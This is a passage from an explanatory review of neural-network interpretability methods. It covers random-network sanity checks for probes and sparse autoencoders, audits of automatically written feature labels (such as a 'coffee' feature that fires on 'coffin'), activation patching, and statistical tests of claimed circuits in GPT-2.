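Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that these results partly reflect the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map and a map from a random network may both highlight it. In one of the tasks they built to avoid this problem, each image showed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with the random one, so it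 passed the check on this task.

The two studies are compatible. Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but its map of an ordinary photograph with one central object is poor evidence that it has done so. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that a carefully designed version of the check may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

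Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- copies with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones, either with or without the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that tokens start out as)
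- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for a token every time the token appeared.

A language model then described each sampled feature based on text that activated it, and used the description to predict which highlighted tokens would activate the feature. The researchers scored these predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

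In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in small models. This fits an earlier study of one-layer models, in which trained and random models had distinct scores. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

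The overlap arises partly because a random network still gives each token consistent numbers, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on, say, the word "Tuesday". That feature is easy to describe and its description is easy to confirm, but the network didn't have to learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there are more abstract, while in random models it tended to stay lower. The usual score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more in trained networks than in random ones, and that their criticism is of the score.

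In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Heap's, describe a measure that separates trained networks from random ones more clearly. They trained one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output, with 32 features active in each at a time. They then calculated how much a small change in each active input feature would change each active output feature, which gives a 32 × 32 table. Trained networks consistently had fewer large entries than random ones, so each output feature depended on fewer input features. The difference appeared with ordinary SAEs and was larger with SAEs trained to keep the table sparse. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary, but it suggests that the connections between features are better evidence of what a network has learned than how easy the features are to describe.

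Researchers can also randomise the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but held parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

Those figures make SAEs look worse than they should. The closest matches came from a version in which each feature's direction could move during training, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that training picked out, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for random directions, so the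 experiment does show that these benchmarks are weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that some scores got worse as the SAE trained, which is another reason to doubt the benchmarks.

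### Turning the comparison into a test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general procedure for these comparisons:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and a null model that lacks whatever the claim is about.
2. Run the full analysis on the real network and record its score.
3. Create *B* random versions of the null and run the identical analysis on each.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

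The formula treats the real network as one more draw. If the real network were no different from the nulls, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1).

Suppose a probe detects whether a prompt is about France with 84% accuracy in a trained network. A researcher gives the network new random weights 20 times, trains the same kind of probe each time, and gets scores between 66% and 79%. None of these scores reaches 84%, so *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of them had been 85%, *p* would have been 2/21, or about 0.095.

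With 20 draws, *p* cannot go below about 0.048, even if the trained network scores 99%. With 100 draws, the minimum is about 0.0099. The researcher should therefore also report the size of the gap between the trained and random networks' scores.

The researcher also has to correct for multiple comparisons. If they test 12 layers separately and apply the Bonferroni correction, each layer needs *p* below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 draws. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer from each random network takes fewer draws. In general, the researcher has to repeat on the random networks every choice they made after seeing results. If they picked the most convincing feature out of thousands in the real network, they have to pick the most convincing one from each random network as well.

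*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment in film reviews.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing on 1,000 sentences. None beat the random networks by a statistically significant margin, although the gap grew in later layers.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT predicted whether each word was a noun, a verb and so on. Only the middle layers significantly beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
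- **Locations of places.** Probes on a 160-million-weight Pythia model predicted latitude and longitude from place names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After the signal had passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. In the trained model it rose slightly instead, and by the final layers the difference from the random networks was about 25 standard deviations.

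The test measures what training added, so the results for sentiment and parts of speech don't show that trained BERT lacks the information. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words and survives the random layers, so a probe can read it from either network. A small addition can also go undetected if there are too few sentences, which may have happened with sentiment in the later layers.

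### Choosing a null

The result means something different for each null, so researchers need to say which one they used.

| Null | What it destroys | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | The result depends on training |
| Random weights, trained embeddings kept | Everything learned after the embeddings | The later layers add something |
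| One block with new random weights | What that block learned | The result depends on that block |
| Randomly rotated activations | The match between directions and particular neurons or later layers | The result depends on those specific directions |
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and labels | The score is not just a fit to noise |

A test can be worthless if it uses the wrong null. A BERT model with random weights would probably beat the shuffled-label null on film reviews, because its activations still contain information about the words. Rotating the activations leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged, so a standard linear probe would score the same before and after. A rotation null makes more sense for a claim about a particular neuron.

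How researchers randomise the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that a trained network resembled networks with random weights on the same scale more closely than it resembled itself before training. They suspect this is because of the overall size of the weights. If so, a researcher who compares a trained network only with its untrained version could mistake a difference in scale for something the network has learned.

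### What the test costs and what it leaves open

Running this test on a probe takes little compute, even for a large model, because nobody has to retrain the language model. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires at most one extra run of the inputs through the model. Each new draw of random weights means computing the activations again, but the probes train quickly.

Testing SAEs takes much more compute because each random network needs its own SAE. Farnik and colleagues trained an SAE on the smallest Pythia model in 33 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so 20 draws would take about 11 hours. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre chip for each SAE on a model with two billion weights, so 20 draws at a single layer would take about 240 hours. Twenty draws may be unrealistic for the SAEs with millions of features that companies train on their largest models.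 One or two random baselines would still show roughly how much of a score doesn't depend on the network's training, but they would be too few to produce a small *p*.

Comparison with a random network is a reasonable minimum to expect for any claim about what a network has learned. *Position* describes comparing a model with its random initialisation as a simple way to bring the training process into interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting these artefacts "a very low bar", because outperforming a random network rules out only one rival explanation. A feature that passes this test might still have the wrong label or carry information that the network never uses. Even if a proposed circuit passes, an incompatible circuit might fit just as well, which is the problem of identifiability.

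Nor does the test detect errors in the training data, such as the false shrimp-virus values in the cancer study.

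## Checking whether a feature means what its label says

A "deception feature" in a company's report is a numbered unit in an SAE with a short description attached. A language model usually wrote that description, because nobody can read examples for millions of features.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Researchers run a large body of text through the network and record where each feature is active. They then show a language model the passages where one feature was most active and ask what they have in common. The answer, such as "mentions of coffee", becomes the label.

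The language model wrote the label to fit passages where the feature was strongly active, so citing those passages as evidence for the label is circular. This evidence also leaves out passages where the feature was only weakly active, and passages that match the label but didn't activate the feature.

Most teams therefore add a scoring step, in which a language model is given the label and some new passages and predicts how active the feature is on each one. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a typical version. They also give the labelling model passages where the feature is weakly active or inactive, and their score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity. Other teams ask the scoring model whether the feature is active on each passage and count the correct answers.

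The score is only as good as the new passages, because they have to include some that could expose a wrong label. A label can fail in two ways:

- **Precision** is the share of the passages activating the feature that are about the concept. It is low if a "coffee" feature is also active on other things.
- **Recall** is the share of the passages about the concept that activate the feature. It is low if a "coffee" feature misses most mentions of coffee.

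Some papers on feature labels swap the meanings of these two words because they treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity. All the figures below use the definitions given here.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In this table, overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

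| Proposed label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" fits the pictures that activate the neuron as well as "pet" does. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that "animal" is wrong, but a list of top examples leaves them out. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring measures gave a lower score when a correct label was made too narrow or too broad. Only five passed both tests. Measures that use only the most strongly activating inputs failed, as did those that use a mixture of top and random inputs.

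Adding random passages often fails to expose a wrong label, because most concepts are rare. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". If a scorer uses five top passages and five random ones, and one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the random passages exposes the mistake is about 0.5%. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score, even though the neuron responds to only half of what the label describes.

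Rarity also makes low precision hard to notice. Suppose one passage in a thousand is about coffee, and a feature is active on 90% of those and on 1% of all others. In 100,000 passages, it will be active on 90 about coffee and 999 about something else, so its precision is only about 8%. In a test with equal numbers of coffee passages and random ones, its precision would be about 99%.

Huang and colleagues audited labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% or so with the best label scores and wrote test sentences for each. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and 50% of the sentences that activated it fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was not active on "Thursday" in one sentence but was active on a sentence about Philadelphia. The audit shows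 that a label with a high score can still be a poor description of when a neuron is active. It covered only single neurons, so SAE features should do better.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known SAE features come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Earlier work had mostly used small models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. They claimed that SAEs produce interpretable features in large models and that these features can be used to steer them. They also reported that many features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

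"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured precision, which it calls specificity, for four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated roughly 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations matched the labels very well. Weaker ones matched less well, and the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

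Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for errors in code more thoroughly, using near misses. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to typos in code. When they increased the feature's activation on a prompt containing correct code, the model produced an invented error message.

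Steering also supported the bridge label. When Templeton and colleagues set that feature to ten times its maximum natural activity, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen their labels from the texts that activated the features, and then intervened on prompts where the features were inactive. The labels could have failed to predict the effects of steering, so this result is much better evidence than a list of the passages that most activate the feature.

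Templeton and colleagues picked the four features because they were easy to interpret, and warned that they were not representative. They therefore also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and found that the features were easier to label and more specific on average. This shows that features are an improvement on neurons, but not that most of the labels are right. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the scoring method was also a correlation on top-activating and random examples, and that kind of measure failed their tests.

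Templeton and colleagues said recall was hard to measure rigorously. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. Some concepts seemed to have no feature. The model could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

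Templeton and colleagues had no list of Claude's true features to compare with the ones they had identified. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial data with known features, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Templeton and colleagues also cautioned readers not to infer too much from their features for deception and power-seeking, because a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

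### A coffee feature that is active on coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried Anthropic's method on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. There is one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, each with 32,768 features. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels. The researchers used Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can look up features, test them on text and steer with them.

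Ronge and colleagues first looked for a feature that fit its label as well as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and found it in layer 18. Feature 9463, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English paragraph and on the equivalent words in German and Japanese translations. It missed some specialist terms, such as "portafilter" and "crema". They also wrote sentences for each point on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 3, and the feature's activity rose at every step.

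Steering the feature also changed the model's output in the way its label suggested. The unmodified model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and steering with a coefficient of 2 changed this to coffee. When prompted for the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil, the unmodified model produced "100% Arabica coffee", but with a coefficient of −2 it produced "100% natural". Three features for more abstract things (regret, lists and phrases like "would have") also behaved as their labels suggested.

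Other labels were wrong. Feature 30028 in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against it on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals". Another was supposed to represent exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also responded to a photographer's exposure settings, and steering against it removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras.

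In these three cases, the feature is consistent, because steering it affects the same piece of text it responds to. The label is wrong because it describes a concept that happened to dominate the examples. This mistake could still be serious, since anyone who suppressed the "coffee" feature to stop a model from discussing coffee would also change how it writes about funerals.

A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone. Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee-related features in layer 18, using a set of ten terms chosen to fit each label. The matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the sets. The features don't seem to differ in the ways their labels suggest.

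Steering results also depended on the layer and the coefficient. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often had little effect. On the prompt "My favorite sport is", a tennis feature changed the answer from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, and by 8 the grammar was starting to break down. A feature for pigeons made the model name the American robin at every reported coefficient.

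Some of these steering failures may be less serious than they look. Ronge and colleagues generated text with some randomness but fixed the random seed, so the switch to soccer might not recur with a different seed. They also did not measure how often each result occurs across many prompts.

The study also can't show how common bad labels are, because Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand. They say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also used a different model from Anthropic's and far smaller SAEs. Larger SAEs often split a broad feature into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE and eleven in their largest. A larger SAE for Llama might therefore have separate features for coffee and coffins. The coffin feature is also close to the model's output, whereas Anthropic chose the middle layer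 because it expected to find abstract features there. The difference in layers wouldn't explain the Morocco and exposure features, which are both in layer 18.

The study reproduced the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on another model, so it doesn't refute that paper. Readers may make the stronger assumption that they can trust a feature's automatic label without testing it, and the study's failures are evidence against that. Ronge and colleagues found no consistent way to tell from a description alone whether a feature would behave as described.

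### How often features miss their own concept

Measuring how common a problem is requires a random sample of features. To study recall, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, randomly sampled 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for 10 new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. The language model never saw a label, so a bad label could not cause a low score.

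Most features did well on the new passages, but a high label score didn't guarantee this. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared some of them with the original passages without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

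The 6% is probably too low for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features, because they excluded those that were rarely active and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened.

They also found that recall fell as SAEs got larger, so a larger SAE for Llama might fix the coffin problem but cause others. One known cause of low recall is absorption, in which a specialised feature, such as "algebra", activates instead of a broader one, such as "maths", on some passages that fit both. Every passage that activates the "maths" feature would still be about maths, so reading those passages wouldn't reveal the ones it missed.

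### Whether well-labelled features are useful

If features match the concepts in their labels, they should be useful for practical tasks that involve those concepts. Smith and colleagues tested this by training detectors for prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

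A simple probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the hardest test. Single SAE features did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. A probe that combined about 20 features could fit the data, but it did noticeably worse than the simple probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

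The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. Another possible explanation is that "harmful intent" is not a single concept in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it.

Smith and colleagues concluded that their team should give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They did not call SAEs useless, and one SAE feature helped them find a flaw in their data. The feature seemed to detect question marks, yet it was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. This led them to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the SAE with a simple probe. The probe benefited from this correction, so its lead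 may understate how useful the SAE was.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions on a wider range of datasets. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods without SAEs were also about as good as SAEs at finding problems in the data. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says the DeepMind team has since moved from complete reverse-engineering towards work that it can test on measurable tasks.

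Features that are poor detectors might still be good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE a label score, based on how well a language model could predict its features' activity from their labels. They also gave it a steering score from 0 to 2, which is higher when the text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

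They then took every possible pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the better labels also steered better. Kendall's coefficient, which summarises these comparisons, is 1 if the two rankings always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree. The coefficient was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. The link was strongest among SAEs with the fewest active features and disappeared among those with the most.

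Wang and colleagues also improved steering by changing how they selected features. They amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed, and kept the features that caused large changes. Average steering scores at least doubled on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. Part of that gain probably comes from choosing the best-performing group of features for each SAE, and the scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. However, this is one of the more encouraging recent results for SAEs, because it suggests that they contain useful features that researchers had failed to select.

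After this selection, the correlation between label scores and steering scores fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A high average label score is therefore a poor reason to expect an SAE to steer well. These scores describe whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE.

Smith and colleagues point out that an average can also mislead because it usually gives every feature equal weight, although some are active thousands of times more often than others. An SAE could have a million rare features with excellent labels while a few constantly active, uninterpretable ones account for most of its activity. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

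### Checks to run in a feature browser

A reader who doubts a feature's label in an open model can test it on a site such as Neuronpedia without writing code. Most of these checks follow those of Ronge and colleagues.

1. **Write new sentences that fit the label.** They should include indirect references, unusual examples and other languages. This tests recall. Twenty successes out of twenty are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.
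2. **Write near misses.** For "coffee", these would include words that look similar ("coffin"), neighbouring concepts (tea) and typical contexts without the concept ("a cup of poison"). For a word with several meanings, such as "exposure", each meaning needs its own sentence. This tests precision far better than random text.
3. **Try the key word alone and in different contexts.** A feature may depend on the surrounding phrase more than on the concept.
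4. **Look at how often the feature is active.** Its precision can't exceed the frequency of the concept divided by the frequency of the feature. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled as being about climate change that was active on 97% of tokens. Even if 1% of all tokens were about climate change, its precision could be no higher than about 1%.
5. **Search for other features with similar labels.** If several are active on the same sentences, a claim about "the" coffee feature needs to explain why it picked that one. Testing only one of them may also give a misleading picture of how the network handles coffee.
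6. **Steer in both directions, at several strengths and on several prompts.** The output should change in the way the label predicts before the text becomes incoherent. Repeating each prompt with different random seeds shows whether a change is stable, and steering with an unrelated feature at a similar strength serves as a control.

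## Testing a claimed mechanism by intervening in the network

An accurate feature label describes when one part of a network is active, while a claim about a mechanism describes how several parts work together to produce an answer. For example, when GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, is given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", it continues with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and others traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

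### What counts as a test

Suppose a sceptic thinks the name movers just copy whichever name came first. Both this account and the published one predict "Mary" here, so testing more sentences of this form won't distinguish them. Researchers could distinguish them by leaving the words unchanged and editing the internal signal so that it marks "Mary" as the repeated name. The published account would then predict "John", while the sceptic's would still predict "Mary".

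This test is worth running because either account could fail it. The researchers should first write down the predicted answer and roughly how big a change they expect, because it is easy to fit a story to almost any result afterwards. They should also use names and sentence patterns that played no part in finding the circuit. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend testing on random samples instead of favourable examples, and reporting the failures. An attribution graph can't replace this testing because it only supplies the hypothesis.

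### Measuring the effect of one component

The standard intervention is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

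To measure how far the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Let *LD* be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The patching score is then:

score = (*LD*patched − *LD*corrupted) / (*LD*clean − *LD*corrupted)

Here is an invented example.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | *LD* |
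|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| Patched | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this component recovers half the difference between the two runs. Because components interact, their separate scores don't have to add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the component is responsible for half the behavior. A score can also be negative if the component makes the right answer less likely.

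The choice of metric can change which components look important. Suppose that, in the corrupted run, all the other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a logit of 17. "Paris" then has a probability of 1.6%. Patching component A raises the logits of both cities by 2, perhaps because A signals that the answer is a city. Patching component B raises "Paris" by 1 and lowers "Rome" by 1. The probability of "Paris" becomes 6.3% with A and 4.5% with B, so A looks more important. But A leaves *LD* unchanged and scores 0 on logit difference, while B scores 0.33. Both metrics are valid, but the probability of "Paris" can rise when a patch raises both cities equally, whereas logit difference changes only when a patch affects the two cities differently.

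Zhang and Nanda found the same kind of disagreement in the Mary-and-John circuit. In one set of experiments, they found none of the three name movers with probability and one with logit difference. Of the four heads that turn attention away from the repeated name, they found two with probability and three with logit difference. In another set, they looked for two heads that work against the right answer, and found only one with probability but both with logit difference. They recommend logit difference partly for this reason. Both metrics still missed most of the name movers, which suggests that patching one head at a time would not have been enough to discover this circuit.

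### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

A patching score describes one component. A claim about a whole circuit usually implies three things:

- **Sufficiency:** the circuit still produces the behaviour when researchers replace the activity of everything outside it, for example with zeros or with activations from a corrupted prompt.
- **Necessity:** the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour without the circuit.
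- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit contributes, so removing any of them makes it noticeably worse.

A circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, as when a network has two circuits that can each do the task. A sufficient circuit can also contain useless parts, because adding them usually leaves it sufficient.

Evidence that a component is necessary is especially easy to misread. In Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, the transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed did generic jobs such as part of an addition, but three games were too few to reveal this. If a transistor were specific to one game, all other software would run without it, so another program that needs the same step of addition would show that it isn't.

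Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the three properties into statistical tests. Their strict versions work as follows:

- **Equivalence** tests sufficiency. If the circuit matches the full model, each should outscore the other about equally often. With the tolerance the researchers chose, the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
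- **Independence** tests necessity. Once the researchers disable the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality** compares each connection in the circuit with connections that are presumably useless. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove a connection from that path, and measure the change. A real part of the circuit should matter more than that.

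The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was certain. The other four came from trained networks.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Reverse a sequence; count a symbol's share of it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
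| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a code comment | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Name the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Continue "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller networks that researchers trained for study.

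Despite these failures, the original researchers had evidently found parts of GPT-2 that matter for these tasks. In more lenient tests by Shi and colleagues, the Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits imitated the full model better than random circuits did, even when the random ones were 90% as large as the whole network. But the original researchers had evidently not identified exactly which connections belong in each circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, or a fifth of the Mary-and-John circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuit imitated the model.

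The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. A circuit passes a strict test when the data show no violation, which can happen because the test isn't sensitive enough to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

The researchers also knocked out both GPT-2 circuits. Strangely, replacing a circuit's activity with activity from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole network's activity in the same way. This did not happen when they replaced the activity with zeros. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged by knockout damage alone.

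### How interventions mislead

**Backup pathways** can hide what a component does. Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 1, so the measured effect is a third of A's normal contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues observed this compensation in language models in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

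Layers can also counteract each other when nobody has intervened. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to a model's activations. In five of seven model families, the cosine similarity between these contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer therefore also removes what the next layer would have corrected, and the experimenter sees only the net effect. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so its much-studied circuits may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to ablation.

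Unnatural activations are another source of error. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the network's normal range. This can be harmless if later layers process the unusual activations like ordinary ones, but it can also trigger behaviour unrelated to the natural mechanism.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One swaps a word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", which produces an ordinary sentence. The other adds large random noise to the numbers that represent the word. Earlier work with noise suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in a band of early and middle MLP layers, with a peak around layer 16. With word swaps, that peak was barely visible. In the Mary-and-John task, noise also made one attention head look harmful, although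 earlier evidence showed that it helps by detecting the repeated name. The head's usual pattern of attention largely disappeared under the noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that all results from noise are wrong, but they recommend word swaps.

A patch can succeed through a **dormant pathway**, a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by patching a single direction within a component on the Mary-and-John task.

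A component with only two numbers is enough to show how. Say the first number is 1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Rome, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, but any positive value would push the output towards "Paris". A researcher patches along the diagonal direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71), taking the source activation *s* = (1, 0) from a Paris prompt and inserting it into a Rome prompt, where the activation is *h* = (−1, 0):

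*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*h*)*v* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "Paris". The direction distinguishes the two cities and controls the answer, but the network never used it to get from the city to the answer. Patching the two numbers separately would expose the problem, because patching the first has no effect on the output and patching the second just replaces 0 with 0. Checking whether (0, 1) ever occurs on a natural prompt would also expose it.

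### When several circuits fit equally well

The results of even a carefully designed intervention may fit more than one explanation. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence fits only one. The logical function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows why the evidence might fit several.

| *a* | *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* only | *b* only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
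| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

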